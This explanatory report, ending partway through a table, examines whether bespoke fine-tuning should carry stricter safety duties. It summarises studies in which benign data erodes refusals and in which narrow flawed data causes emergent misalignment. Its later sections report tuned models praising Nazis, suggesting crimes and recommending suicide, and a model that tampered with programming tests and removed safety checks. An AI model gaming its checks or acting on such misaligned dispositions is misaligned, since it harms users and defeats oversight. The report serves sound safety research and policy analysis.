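# Bespoke fine-tuning for customers and the safety duties of AI developers

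## What bespoke fine-tuning is and which safety duties are in question

Bespoke fine-tuning is further training that the developer of a general AI model carries out, or helps carry out, for one named client. A bank might want a version that knows its compliance rules, or a defence ministry one that can handle classified documents. These developers sell their general models to all customers in the same form. The policy question is whether bespoke versions should carry stricter safety duties than general models and, if so, which duties and who should bear them.

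### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model its command of language and its general knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples or rewards, which changes the weights again. The starting model is the model before fine-tuning.

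In supervised fine-tuning, the customer provides examples by collecting requests of the kind its staff will make and writing a good answer to each. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights until the model tends to produce similar answers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires only 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores each answer. The system generates several answers to each prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* trains a model to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on giving the right verdict (yes, no or needs review) and half on how well the explanation fits the policy. Training this way favours whatever the customer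 chose to measure. OpenAI points out that this can include safety, but nothing in this example checks whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

Either method can adjust every weight in the model, which takes a great deal of memory. An adapter is the cheaper route. *LoRA* (2021), the paper behind the most familiar kind, introduced a method that freezes each original matrix of weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is then added to it:

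W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method reduced the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000.

Training only a few values can still change a model's behaviour a lot. Thinking Machines, which provides fine-tuning tools, reports in its *LoRA primer* that even very small adapters do as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. A safety rule that applied only above some share of altered weights would therefore exempt much of the fine-tuning it was meant to cover.

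### Why the refusals are exposed

Customers can also adapt a model without fine-tuning it. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the customer places ahead of every conversation. With document retrieval, software finds relevant passages in the customer's files and adds them to the model's input. OpenAI's *Model optimization* treats both as forms of prompting and advises that good prompts may be all a customer needs.

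Retrieval, agents and tools sometimes fall short. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the software firm C3 AI, whose in-house programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11 percent of the firm's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised that to around 60 percent, but each response took roughly two minutes. The information company Thomson Reuters tried simple adapter tuning, which improved results on the targeted tasks but made other abilities worse. Those losses concerned usefulness, but there is no obvious reason why safety could not deteriorate in the same way.

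Prompts and retrieval don't change a model's weights, so the developer's tests of the starting model still describe the weights in use. Clever prompts can also get around safeguards, but that is a weakness of the model the developer tested. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the earlier test results describe a different set of weights from the one in use.

The trained refusals are stored in those weights. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied two pairs of small open models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and gave the hybrid 30 harmful prompts that the partner had previously answered. Each layer of these models has two main parts, feed-forward and attention. In one pair, copying only the feed-forward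 weights produced 27 refusals, while copying only the attention weights produced 10. In the other pair, the feed-forward weights produced 17 refusals and the attention weights produced none.

These are small samples from models with seven or eight billion weights, and the picture in a leading commercial model may be less clear-cut. Still, the refusals transferred with ordinary weights, without a separate safety component. Thinking Machines recommends applying adapters to all the weight matrices, especially the feed-forward ones, because tuning works better that way. Good tuning practice therefore changes the part of the network where Zong and colleagues found most of the refusal behaviour. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and only routes it to a refusal, and that even harmless tuning data can disturb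 this routing.

Other safeguards lie outside the weights: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and contract terms. Fine-tuning does not change them, but whether the filters and monitoring still operate depends on who runs the tuned model.

### Three ways to supply a model

A 2025 OpenAI report, quoted by the software company Tessl, compares a general model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned model to a tailored one. The comparison leaves out who does the fine-tuning, which matters a great deal for safety duties.

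| | Off-the-shelf model | Self-service fine-tuning | Bespoke fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the training data | The developer | The customer | The client and the developer together |
| Who holds the weights | The developer, or anyone if it publishes them | The provider of the tool, or the customer if it downloaded them | The developer or the client, as they agree |
| Who knows the end use | Each customer; the developer only in outline | The customer; the provider can guess from the data | Both, at least at the start |
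| Who can watch the model in operation | The developer, if it hosts the model and keeps records | The provider if it hosts the model, otherwise only the customer | Whoever hosts it |

OpenAI is phasing out its self-service fine-tuning tool. It closed the tool on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and no customer will be able to start a new job after January 6, 2027. Microsoft extended training on two older OpenAI models for its existing customers, and said hundreds of customers were using tuned versions. OpenAI's tool automatically screens training files before a job can run. A customer that tunes downloaded weights on its own machines faces no such check, and that kind of tuning is common. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts over 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions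 of others.

The French developer Mistral AI says in *Custom model training* that it has more than 100 custom models in production, and it lists the chip-equipment maker ASML and the defence company Helsing among its partners. In March 2026 it launched Forge, a system that companies use to build models on their own data. DevStyler reports that Mistral's engineers work directly with the customer, who makes the final decisions. According to Mistral AI's *Forge*, the customer can run the resulting model in its own data centre, in a private cloud or on Mistral's machines.

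So a developer may know a lot about a bespoke model's purpose but be unable to see what it does in use. Hosting the model does not fully solve this, because some customers insist on zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports a dispute between the two companies over such policies at a time when customers increasingly want guaranteed control of their data. To be meaningful, monitoring duties have to match what each side can see under the contract.

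### The duties, and what "stricter" could mean

Six duties are at issue. Testing means measuring how the model behaves before it is delivered, including on requests it should refuse. For a fine-tuned model, the contested part is retesting, which means running the safety tests again instead of relying on the starting model's results. Disclosure means telling the client, a regulator or the public what the developer changed and what the tests found. Use limits restrict what the client may do with the model, by contract or by technical means. Monitoring means looking for misuse and malfunction once the model is in use, and incident reporting means reporting problems to someone who can act on them. Liability determines who pays for harm after it occurs, and the parties decide for themselves which precautions are worth taking.

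Existing guidance covers most of these duties but was not written with a single client in mind. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sets out practices for evaluation, public reporting, documentation, use restrictions and monitoring. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, sorts these practices by how capable the model is and how the developer releases it: open access, restricted access through a hosted service, closed development or research release. A model that a developer trains for one ministry and installs on the ministry's own servers fits none of these release types well. Partnership on AI also encourages developers to repeat their checks after a significant update, such as one that adds new types of input or connections to live databases. A fine-tune that adds no new ability but makes the model refuse less could easily go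 unchecked, even though one of the listed criteria is whether an update poses novel risks.

Work on who should bear the duties has the same gap. Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies a model that someone else built, and compare regulating these developers with regulating the original ones. In their account, much of the difficulty arises because the original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the modifier may know too little about the underlying model to spot what it has broken. They favour rules that make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, and would regulate modifiers directly where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Bespoke fine-tuning falls largely outside this scheme because the original developer modifies the model itself or works with whoever does, which removes most of this division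 of knowledge. A developer that trained the starting model, saw the tuning data and heard the client explain the purpose cannot easily claim that it lacked information someone else had.

"Stricter" can then mean several things. It can mean more duties, such as requiring incident reports for bespoke models but not for general ones. It can mean a higher standard for a duty that applies to both, such as a lower tolerated failure rate, or a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use) where a general model needs only a test report. It can also mean that a different party has the duty, as when the client tests its own self-service fine-tune but the developer must test a bespoke one. People who agree that bespoke models need "stricter rules" can therefore want opposite contracts. For example, a contract that makes an expert client responsible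 for all testing is stricter on the client but laxer on the developer, and the total amount of testing may rise or fall.

### The arguments on each side

The simplest argument for stricter duties is that the product has changed since its last safety test. If tuning can weaken refusals without anyone intending it, a developer that sells the tuned model based on the old results is vouching for a model it has not tested. A developer that knows the end use can also test for it specifically, for example by checking how a model sorts loan applications, while the maker of a general chatbot can test only for broad categories of misuse. Other industries also have separate rules for altered or custom products. Williams and colleagues cite aviation, where modifications to an aircraft need certification. But separate rules for custom work are not always stricter, so each comparison needs checking before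 it can support the argument.

However, a bespoke model usually has few users, and the client has normally vetted them. A stranger with bad intentions can open an account with a public chatbot far more easily than get a job at a ministry. These limits on access should make misuse less likely, but they do little to prevent accidents, since an honest employee can also act on a bad answer. The client may also be an expert. A drug company knows more about toxicology than the developer does and should be better at judging answers about it. But it may know nothing about how refusals fail after fine-tuning, so it depends on the developer for that.

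Cost is a serious objection to requiring full safety tests for bespoke models. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent of what the model's original training cost, so a full set of safety tests could cost more than the tuning it checks. The expense of testing a general model is spread over millions of users, while for a bespoke model it all falls on a single client. Williams and colleagues also warn that regulation burdens small firms most. They found surprisingly few verified cases of concrete harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to trace a harm back to a modification.

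The remaining objection is reach. General models handle vastly more requests, so an hour of safety work may prevent more harm there. Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how far this goes. Total harm is the number of risky requests, times the share on which the model fails, times the average severity of a failure:

H = N × p × s

Suppose a general model receives 100 million risky requests and fails on 0.1 percent of them, which makes 100,000 failures. A bespoke model receives 10,000 risky requests and, after careless tuning, fails on 5 percent, which makes 500. The bespoke model is 50 times as likely to fail on a given risky request, but the general model produces 200 times as many failures. For the two models to cause the same total harm, the average bespoke failure must be 200 times as severe.

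That condition is demanding but not absurd, since a wrong answer in a military targeting office may be far more than 200 times as harmful as a wrong answer about a recipe. But the general model's failures can also be more severe, because instructions for making a toxin are more dangerous in the hands of an anonymous stranger than in those of a licensed chemist. The number of bespoke models also matters, because 200 like this one would together produce as many failures as the general model, and their total harm could be equal without any difference in severity.

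The comparison is also little help in deciding where to add the next precaution. Halving the general model's failure rate prevents 50,000 failures. Bringing the bespoke model back down to 0.1 percent prevents only 490, but may still be worth the money if it takes only modest retesting and repair. The 5 percent is the hardest number to establish, because someone first has to decide which answers count as failures for this client. For example, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic (2025) announced custom models that refuse less when they handle classified material, so the customer asked for some of the lost refusals.

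## Ordinary training data and lost refusals

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless data and counted how many harmful requests the models answer afterwards. These counts are the main evidence for retesting models after fine-tuning.

### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned two models then in wide use: Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could tune only through OpenAI's self-service tool. They tested both on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 read every answer alongside the policy and scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmful-answer rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

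Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8 to 91.8 percent. No honest client would order that, so the runs with benign data matter more for bespoke work. Alpaca, from Stanford University, and Dolly, from the software company Databricks, are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection about images. A client that wants an assistant for its staff would supply something much like them. A single pass through each dataset had these effects:

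| Starting model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The damage also varied by topic, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. A bank that ordered a custom model would care about at least two of these.

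The team used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so obvious carelessness does not explain the results. Refusals fell further when the team raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, or used smaller batches, so that each step averaged over fewer examples.

### Newer models and the data that harm them

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took the position of a provider that tunes a model on a customer's harmless data. They made 138 tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

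The effect on refusals depended largely on the kind of data. Seven of the models received adapters, each trained on 1,600 examples from a single dataset, with three runs per model for each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. The median rises in harmful answers were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Two datasets built around a single task, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, mostly left refusals unchanged. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points.

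The risk therefore depends on what the client orders. Training a model to sort insurance claims into fixed categories is more like training on the exam questions, while training a general assistant for a ministry's staff is more like training on Alpaca. The OLMo result is a reason to test the narrow models too.

Larger models may keep their refusals slightly better. Among the Qwen3 adapter versions with weakened refusals, the worst one with 14 billion weights answered 36 percent of harmful requests, and the worst one with 32 billion answered 22 percent. Cao and colleagues did not test any larger models.

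Some of the most dramatic figures come from models that a client would probably reject. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all eight billion weights of a Llama 3.1 model on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6 to 75 percent. A version given extra safety training beforehand went from 0 to 60 percent. But the first model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, also fell from 69 to 55 percent, so a developer that checked its work would probably discard the model.

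Researchers disagree about how much individual examples matter. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter!* that a small number of outliers among harmless examples can do severe damage, and that the damage peaks at around 50 to 100 outliers. Guo and colleagues then trained on the 100 examples ranked least risky by each of two methods. Removing the outliers helped, but most of the damage remained, with harmful answers at 53 and 67 percent, compared with 76 percent for 100 random examples.

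Fine-tuning on professional data can weaken refusals much less. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tuned three models with one to three billion weights on material from healthcare, law and finance. In the models that had received safety training, harmful answers rose by only 3.3 points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst combination, Gemma-2 2B on healthcare. Much of the material was exam questions and contract extraction, so the result fits Cao and colleagues' distinction between tasks and open-ended instructions. After training on healthcare or finance, Gemma also lost 6 to 7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A hospital or bank might find that loss more troubling than the change in refusals.

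### Why harmless answers can weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues found that tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so forgetting this distinction does not explain the lost refusals. They used a probe, a simple classifier that separates the two kinds of request using the model's internal numbers. They fitted it to the starting model and applied it unchanged to every tuned version.

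The tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction was weaker by the point where the answer starts. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, even in one that answered 92 percent of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones. The separation was typically 38 percent of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87 percent in those whose refusals had held.

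A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Guo and colleagues therefore intervened directly. They copied the safe model's final-layer state at the start of the answer into the tuned model, which restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones. Starting every answer with a fixed apology also cut harmful answers from 86 to 35 percent in one model and from 60 to 2 percent in another, without changing any weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model and does not erase it.

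Harmless examples can have this effect because they can train the model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. For example, a chemistry teacher might ask a legitimate question that sounds dangerous. The starting model would refuse, but the training data contain a harmless answer, so training on this example makes the model more likely to answer. This does no harm if the change is confined to questions like the teacher's, but if it lowers the model's general tendency to refuse, the model also becomes more likely to answer people who want to hurt someone.

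*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by rewording ordinary requests so that the starting model was more inclined to refuse them, while keeping the original harmless answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples. After training on them, Llama 3.1 scored 2.8 out of 5 for harmfulness on a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 1.1 after training on the unaltered requests. The tuned model refused about as often as before on 200 ordinary requests, so a client that checked only everyday usefulness would not have noticed the change.

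The effect occurred only when the starting model was strongly inclined to refuse the training requests and no superficial feature distinguished them from other requests. When such a feature exists, the model can learn to disregard it and keep its other refusals. In two runs, the starting model refused more than 90 percent of the training requests. After tuning, the model failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests when the training requests had such a feature, and 69 percent when they did not. The effect was also larger when these examples made up more of the dataset. The tuned model failed to refuse 11 percent of harmful requests when these examples were a tenth of a 1,000-example dataset, and 94 percent when they were the whole dataset.

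This mechanism is especially relevant to bespoke work, since some clients order a custom model because the general one refuses too much. A toxicology laboratory's training data would consist largely of harmless answers to requests that a general model tends to decline. Whether honest data of that kind does the same damage is an open question. Wang, Hu and colleagues designed their requests to provoke refusals, and other ways of building such data had weaker effects. A laboratory's requests also share a technical vocabulary, which might help the model confine the change to toxicology, but a developer would have to test for that.

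The same reasoning may explain a result from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They had a small Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then trained it on those. Harmful answers increased far less than after training on the original answers. Training a model on its own answers requires little change in its behaviour, so it is unlikely to disturb the refusals.

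A model can also lose its refusals late in training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first the weights moved quickly in a direction they had linked to harmful training, yet the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed and the score dropped below 1, so an early test would have missed most of the damage.

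### What the remedies recover, and at what cost

The easiest remedy is to choose better training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe answers from 16 to about 5 percent by carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They argue that poor choices often cause the problem and that usefulness and safety need not conflict. Guan and colleagues also suggest a lower learning rate as a simple precaution. Adapters help too, because they restrict how the weights can change. Developers can also use ASAM, a training method that looks for weight values where small changes do little harm.

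A developer can also add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Qi and colleagues mixed them into the tuning data, and Guo and colleagues used them to repair a model after tuning. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable adapter that a developer adds to a tuned model to strengthen its refusals.

Screening the client's data is harder, because ordinary content filters look for harmful text and benign data contain none. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, instead estimate what each example would do to the model. For a training example x, their score is essentially

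score(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S

L(x) is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example's answer. S measures how strongly the model tends to refuse a harmful test request, based on how likely it is to begin its reply with "I" (as in "I can't") rather than "Sure". The symbol ∇ means the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the weights against ∇L. If ∇L and ∇S point the same way, learning the example pushes the model away from refusing, and the score is high.

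The provider first tunes on all the data and runs a safety test. It computes the scores, removes the worst examples and trains again only if the model fails. If no version passes both the safety test and a usefulness test, the provider turns the job down. Computing the scores takes about as much compute as one extra pass through the data.

| Remedy | Harmful answers without it | With it | Task performance |
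|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter instead of full tuning, 100 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 75% | 2% | MMLU 68%, against 55% with full tuning |
| Adapter instead of full tuning, 5,000 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 71% | 45% | MMLU 65%, against 28% |
| ASAM, 100 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 75% | 63% | MMLU 60%, against 55% |
| 500 safety examples mixed into Alpaca (Qi and colleagues) | 32% | 20% | Not measured |
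| 10 safety examples after tuning on 100 (Guo and colleagues) | 60 to 86% | 0% | Mostly stable in similar repairs, but one score fell by 11 points |
| Safety adapter (*SafeGene*) | 40% | 28% | About 90% either way |
| Screening the data (Hu and colleagues) | Varied with the data | Below 6% | Preserved |

The rows come from different models and tests, so comparisons are useful mainly within each row. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is the most worrying case for a client. The model with that adapter kept nearly all its general knowledge, so it would pass an ordinary quality check, yet it answered 45 percent of harmful requests.

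Safety examples do not always help. Qi and colleagues found no further gain from doubling them from 500 to 1,000. When Paramkusham mixed in preferred replies from a large collection of rated conversations, harmful answers rose by almost 10 points on average compared with plain tuning. The choice of examples may explain the difference, because many preferred replies in such collections are helpful answers that contain no refusal. Repairing a model after tuning can also bring harmful answers to zero by making the model refuse too much, which a general-knowledge exam would not detect. Such a repair could undo the change the toxicology laboratory had paid for.

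The screening result is also narrower than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues added harmful examples to the datasets they tested, so they mainly showed that their method finds contamination. If examples throughout a client's dataset each make the model slightly less safe, there may be no small group to remove. The method also assumes that the safety test is reliable.

Nearly all these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning may be safer. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a paper from Amazon, reports that models keep their safeguards when the rewards come from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. Many clients want something that a program can't check as reliably, such as a tactful letter to a customer, and the result may not hold for the graders used on such tasks.

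### How much depends on the test

Fraser and colleagues repeated the same tuning five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the resulting models fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of 440 unsafe requests. A single tuned model could also give different answers to the same request. When asked twice to insult Asian students, one model rebuked the user the first time and wrote the insults the second.

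Cao and colleagues saw even larger gaps. Their three runs for each model and dataset differed by 5 points in the typical case and by 26 in the worst. Their test had 288 harmful requests, and at a failure rate of 20 percent the standard error from the choice of requests is about 2.4 points:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 288) ≈ 0.024

A difference of 26 points is much too large to be explained by that. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs weakened refusals by 10 points or more and others did not. A developer that retrains a client's model with the same data and settings therefore has to test the model again.

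Trivial errors can distort scoring. Paramkusham's software detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", typed with a straight apostrophe, so it counted refusals with a curly apostrophe as harmful answers. This inflated one model's failure rate several times over and made its safety appear to have collapsed. Paramkusham found and corrected the error.

Even the central finding about Alpaca depends on how the experiment is run. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 answered at least a third of harmful requests after being trained on Alpaca. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained the same model on a cleaned version of Alpaca and saw almost no change. Their experiment also used fewer examples, different test requests and a different scoring method, any of which could explain the difference. If a client and a developer agree on a maximum failure rate, they also need to agree on the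 requests, the scoring, the sampling settings and the number of runs. Otherwise, either side could choose a test that produces the result it wants.

### From these experiments to a client's order

None of these studies examined a bespoke fine-tune made by a developer's own staff. The researchers tuned open models themselves or used OpenAI's self-service tool, and Cao and colleagues only imitated a provider, using public data and a nearly fixed recipe. A developer is better able to protect refusals because it has its original safety data and can repeat parts of the safety training after training on the client's data. Qi and colleagues suspect that their safety examples recovered only part of the loss because the model's original safety training was much more thorough. But a bespoke project may involve far more than 1,600 examples, and the client may want fewer refusals from the start.

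The closest evidence on a provider's influence comes from Fraser and colleagues. When they tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the result was less harmful than the original model, although the same datasets had damaged both open models. A safety evaluation appeared in the log, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards they could not see. The result suggests that a provider can prevent such damage, but outsiders cannot tell what the tuning alone would have done. Together with the open-model results, this is a good reason to retest bespoke models, but not to presume that they are less safe than general ones.

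Generic prompts are a poor substitute for tests in the client's own field. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries, on subjects such as covert poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Guo and colleagues had tested two of the same starting models on generic harmful requests, where Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 6 percent and Qwen2.5 to 7 percent. On the medical queries, Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent and Qwen to 20.7 percent. The two studies used different judges and scoring rules, but a gap this large would matter to any hospital choosing between the models.

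Medical tuning had even less predictable effects. A medical version of Llama 3.1 called UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2 percent of the queries, while another medical version did so for only 4.8 percent. Li and colleagues compared finished models from different makers, so medical data alone cannot account for the difference. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, reports that UltraMedical became consistently safer when the models controlled a robotic health attendant, while three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, became less safe.

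Even a medical refusal test covers only part of what can go wrong in a hospital. Most of Li and colleagues' queries concern people who want to cause harm, but for a nurse the more likely problem is a confident wrong answer about a routine dose. A poison control centre needs answers about lethal amounts, so a refusal there could lead to a death. Refusal tests can also miss broader changes in behaviour, such as those that sometimes follow training on narrow, flawed data. A useful retest of a poison centre's model would include real questions from the centre's callers, with a toxicologist checking the doses.

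## Narrow training data that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on flawed examples from one narrow field can make it behave badly in fields the examples don't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike a model that has only lost some of its refusals, an emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful in reply to a harmless question.

### The insecure-code experiment

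Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole the user had not asked for and gave no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

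In the best-known result, 20 percent of the answers to eight questions were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked those eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is the better guide to how often the problem would come up. That rate would still be far too high for a product that a bank gives its staff.

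*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching version contained the same answers as the harmful one, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The original team suggested that the apparent intent makes the difference, because secretly giving a user faulty code looks malicious, while giving a teacher the example they asked for does not.

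The teaching version still caused some misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and worded the test questions like the teachers' requests, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, while versions trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3 percent. A security company might well order a model that writes faulty code for training exercises. Its developer should state that purpose in the training examples and also test the model with requests worded like them.

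### Bad advice and misaligned characters

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it more misaligned than training it on insecure code did, while training on the correct sets did not make it misaligned at all. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors made the model slightly more misaligned than obvious ones, so a quick look through a client's records may not reveal the danger.

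*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice that had passed safety classifiers, the models gave misaligned answers to the eight original questions 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice.

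To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features that each tend to be active on a particular kind of text. They looked for features that were more active after the bad training. The most important one is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison.

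They then tested whether the feature causes the behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple α of the feature's direction d to the model's internal state h:

h′ = h + αd

Steering with a positive α made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and a negative α suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. When Vetter and colleagues steered a similar feature in the open model Gemma 3 27B, 62 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after the bad training.

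Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pre-training, including villains and people who give sarcastic advice. If the tuning data consistently contain bad advice, strengthening one of these characters is an easy way to predict the answers, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour. This fits the teaching dataset, where a teacher requested the code, so the model can predict it without strengthening a villainous character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken during this training, and that strengthening some of them can realign the model.

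Reinforcement fine-tuning can also cause misalignment if the grader rewards the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. No client would want such a grader, but many might supply one that a model can cheat. A related model learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them. It gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation, but it became more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer. It also removed safety checks more often to make a system more efficient.

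OpenAI also found misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that it had trained, for internal evaluations, to answer harmful requests, including requests for self-harm instructions. Before any further tuning, 7 percent of this model's answers were misaligned. About half of those recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. OpenAI thinks the training to answer harmful requests probably caused this. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data as much as tripled the rate of misaligned answers. This was a single model, and the researchers did not pursue the finding, but it is a good reason for a client that wants fewer refusals to check how the model responds to harmless questions.

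### How much flawed data it takes

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and flawed answers mixed in different proportions. The model became misaligned when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code the flawed share had to reach 75 percent. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the ordinary test still showed no misalignment.

Those thresholds apply only to questions asked neutrally. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, then asked ordinary questions and maritime-themed versions of them.

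| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
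| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

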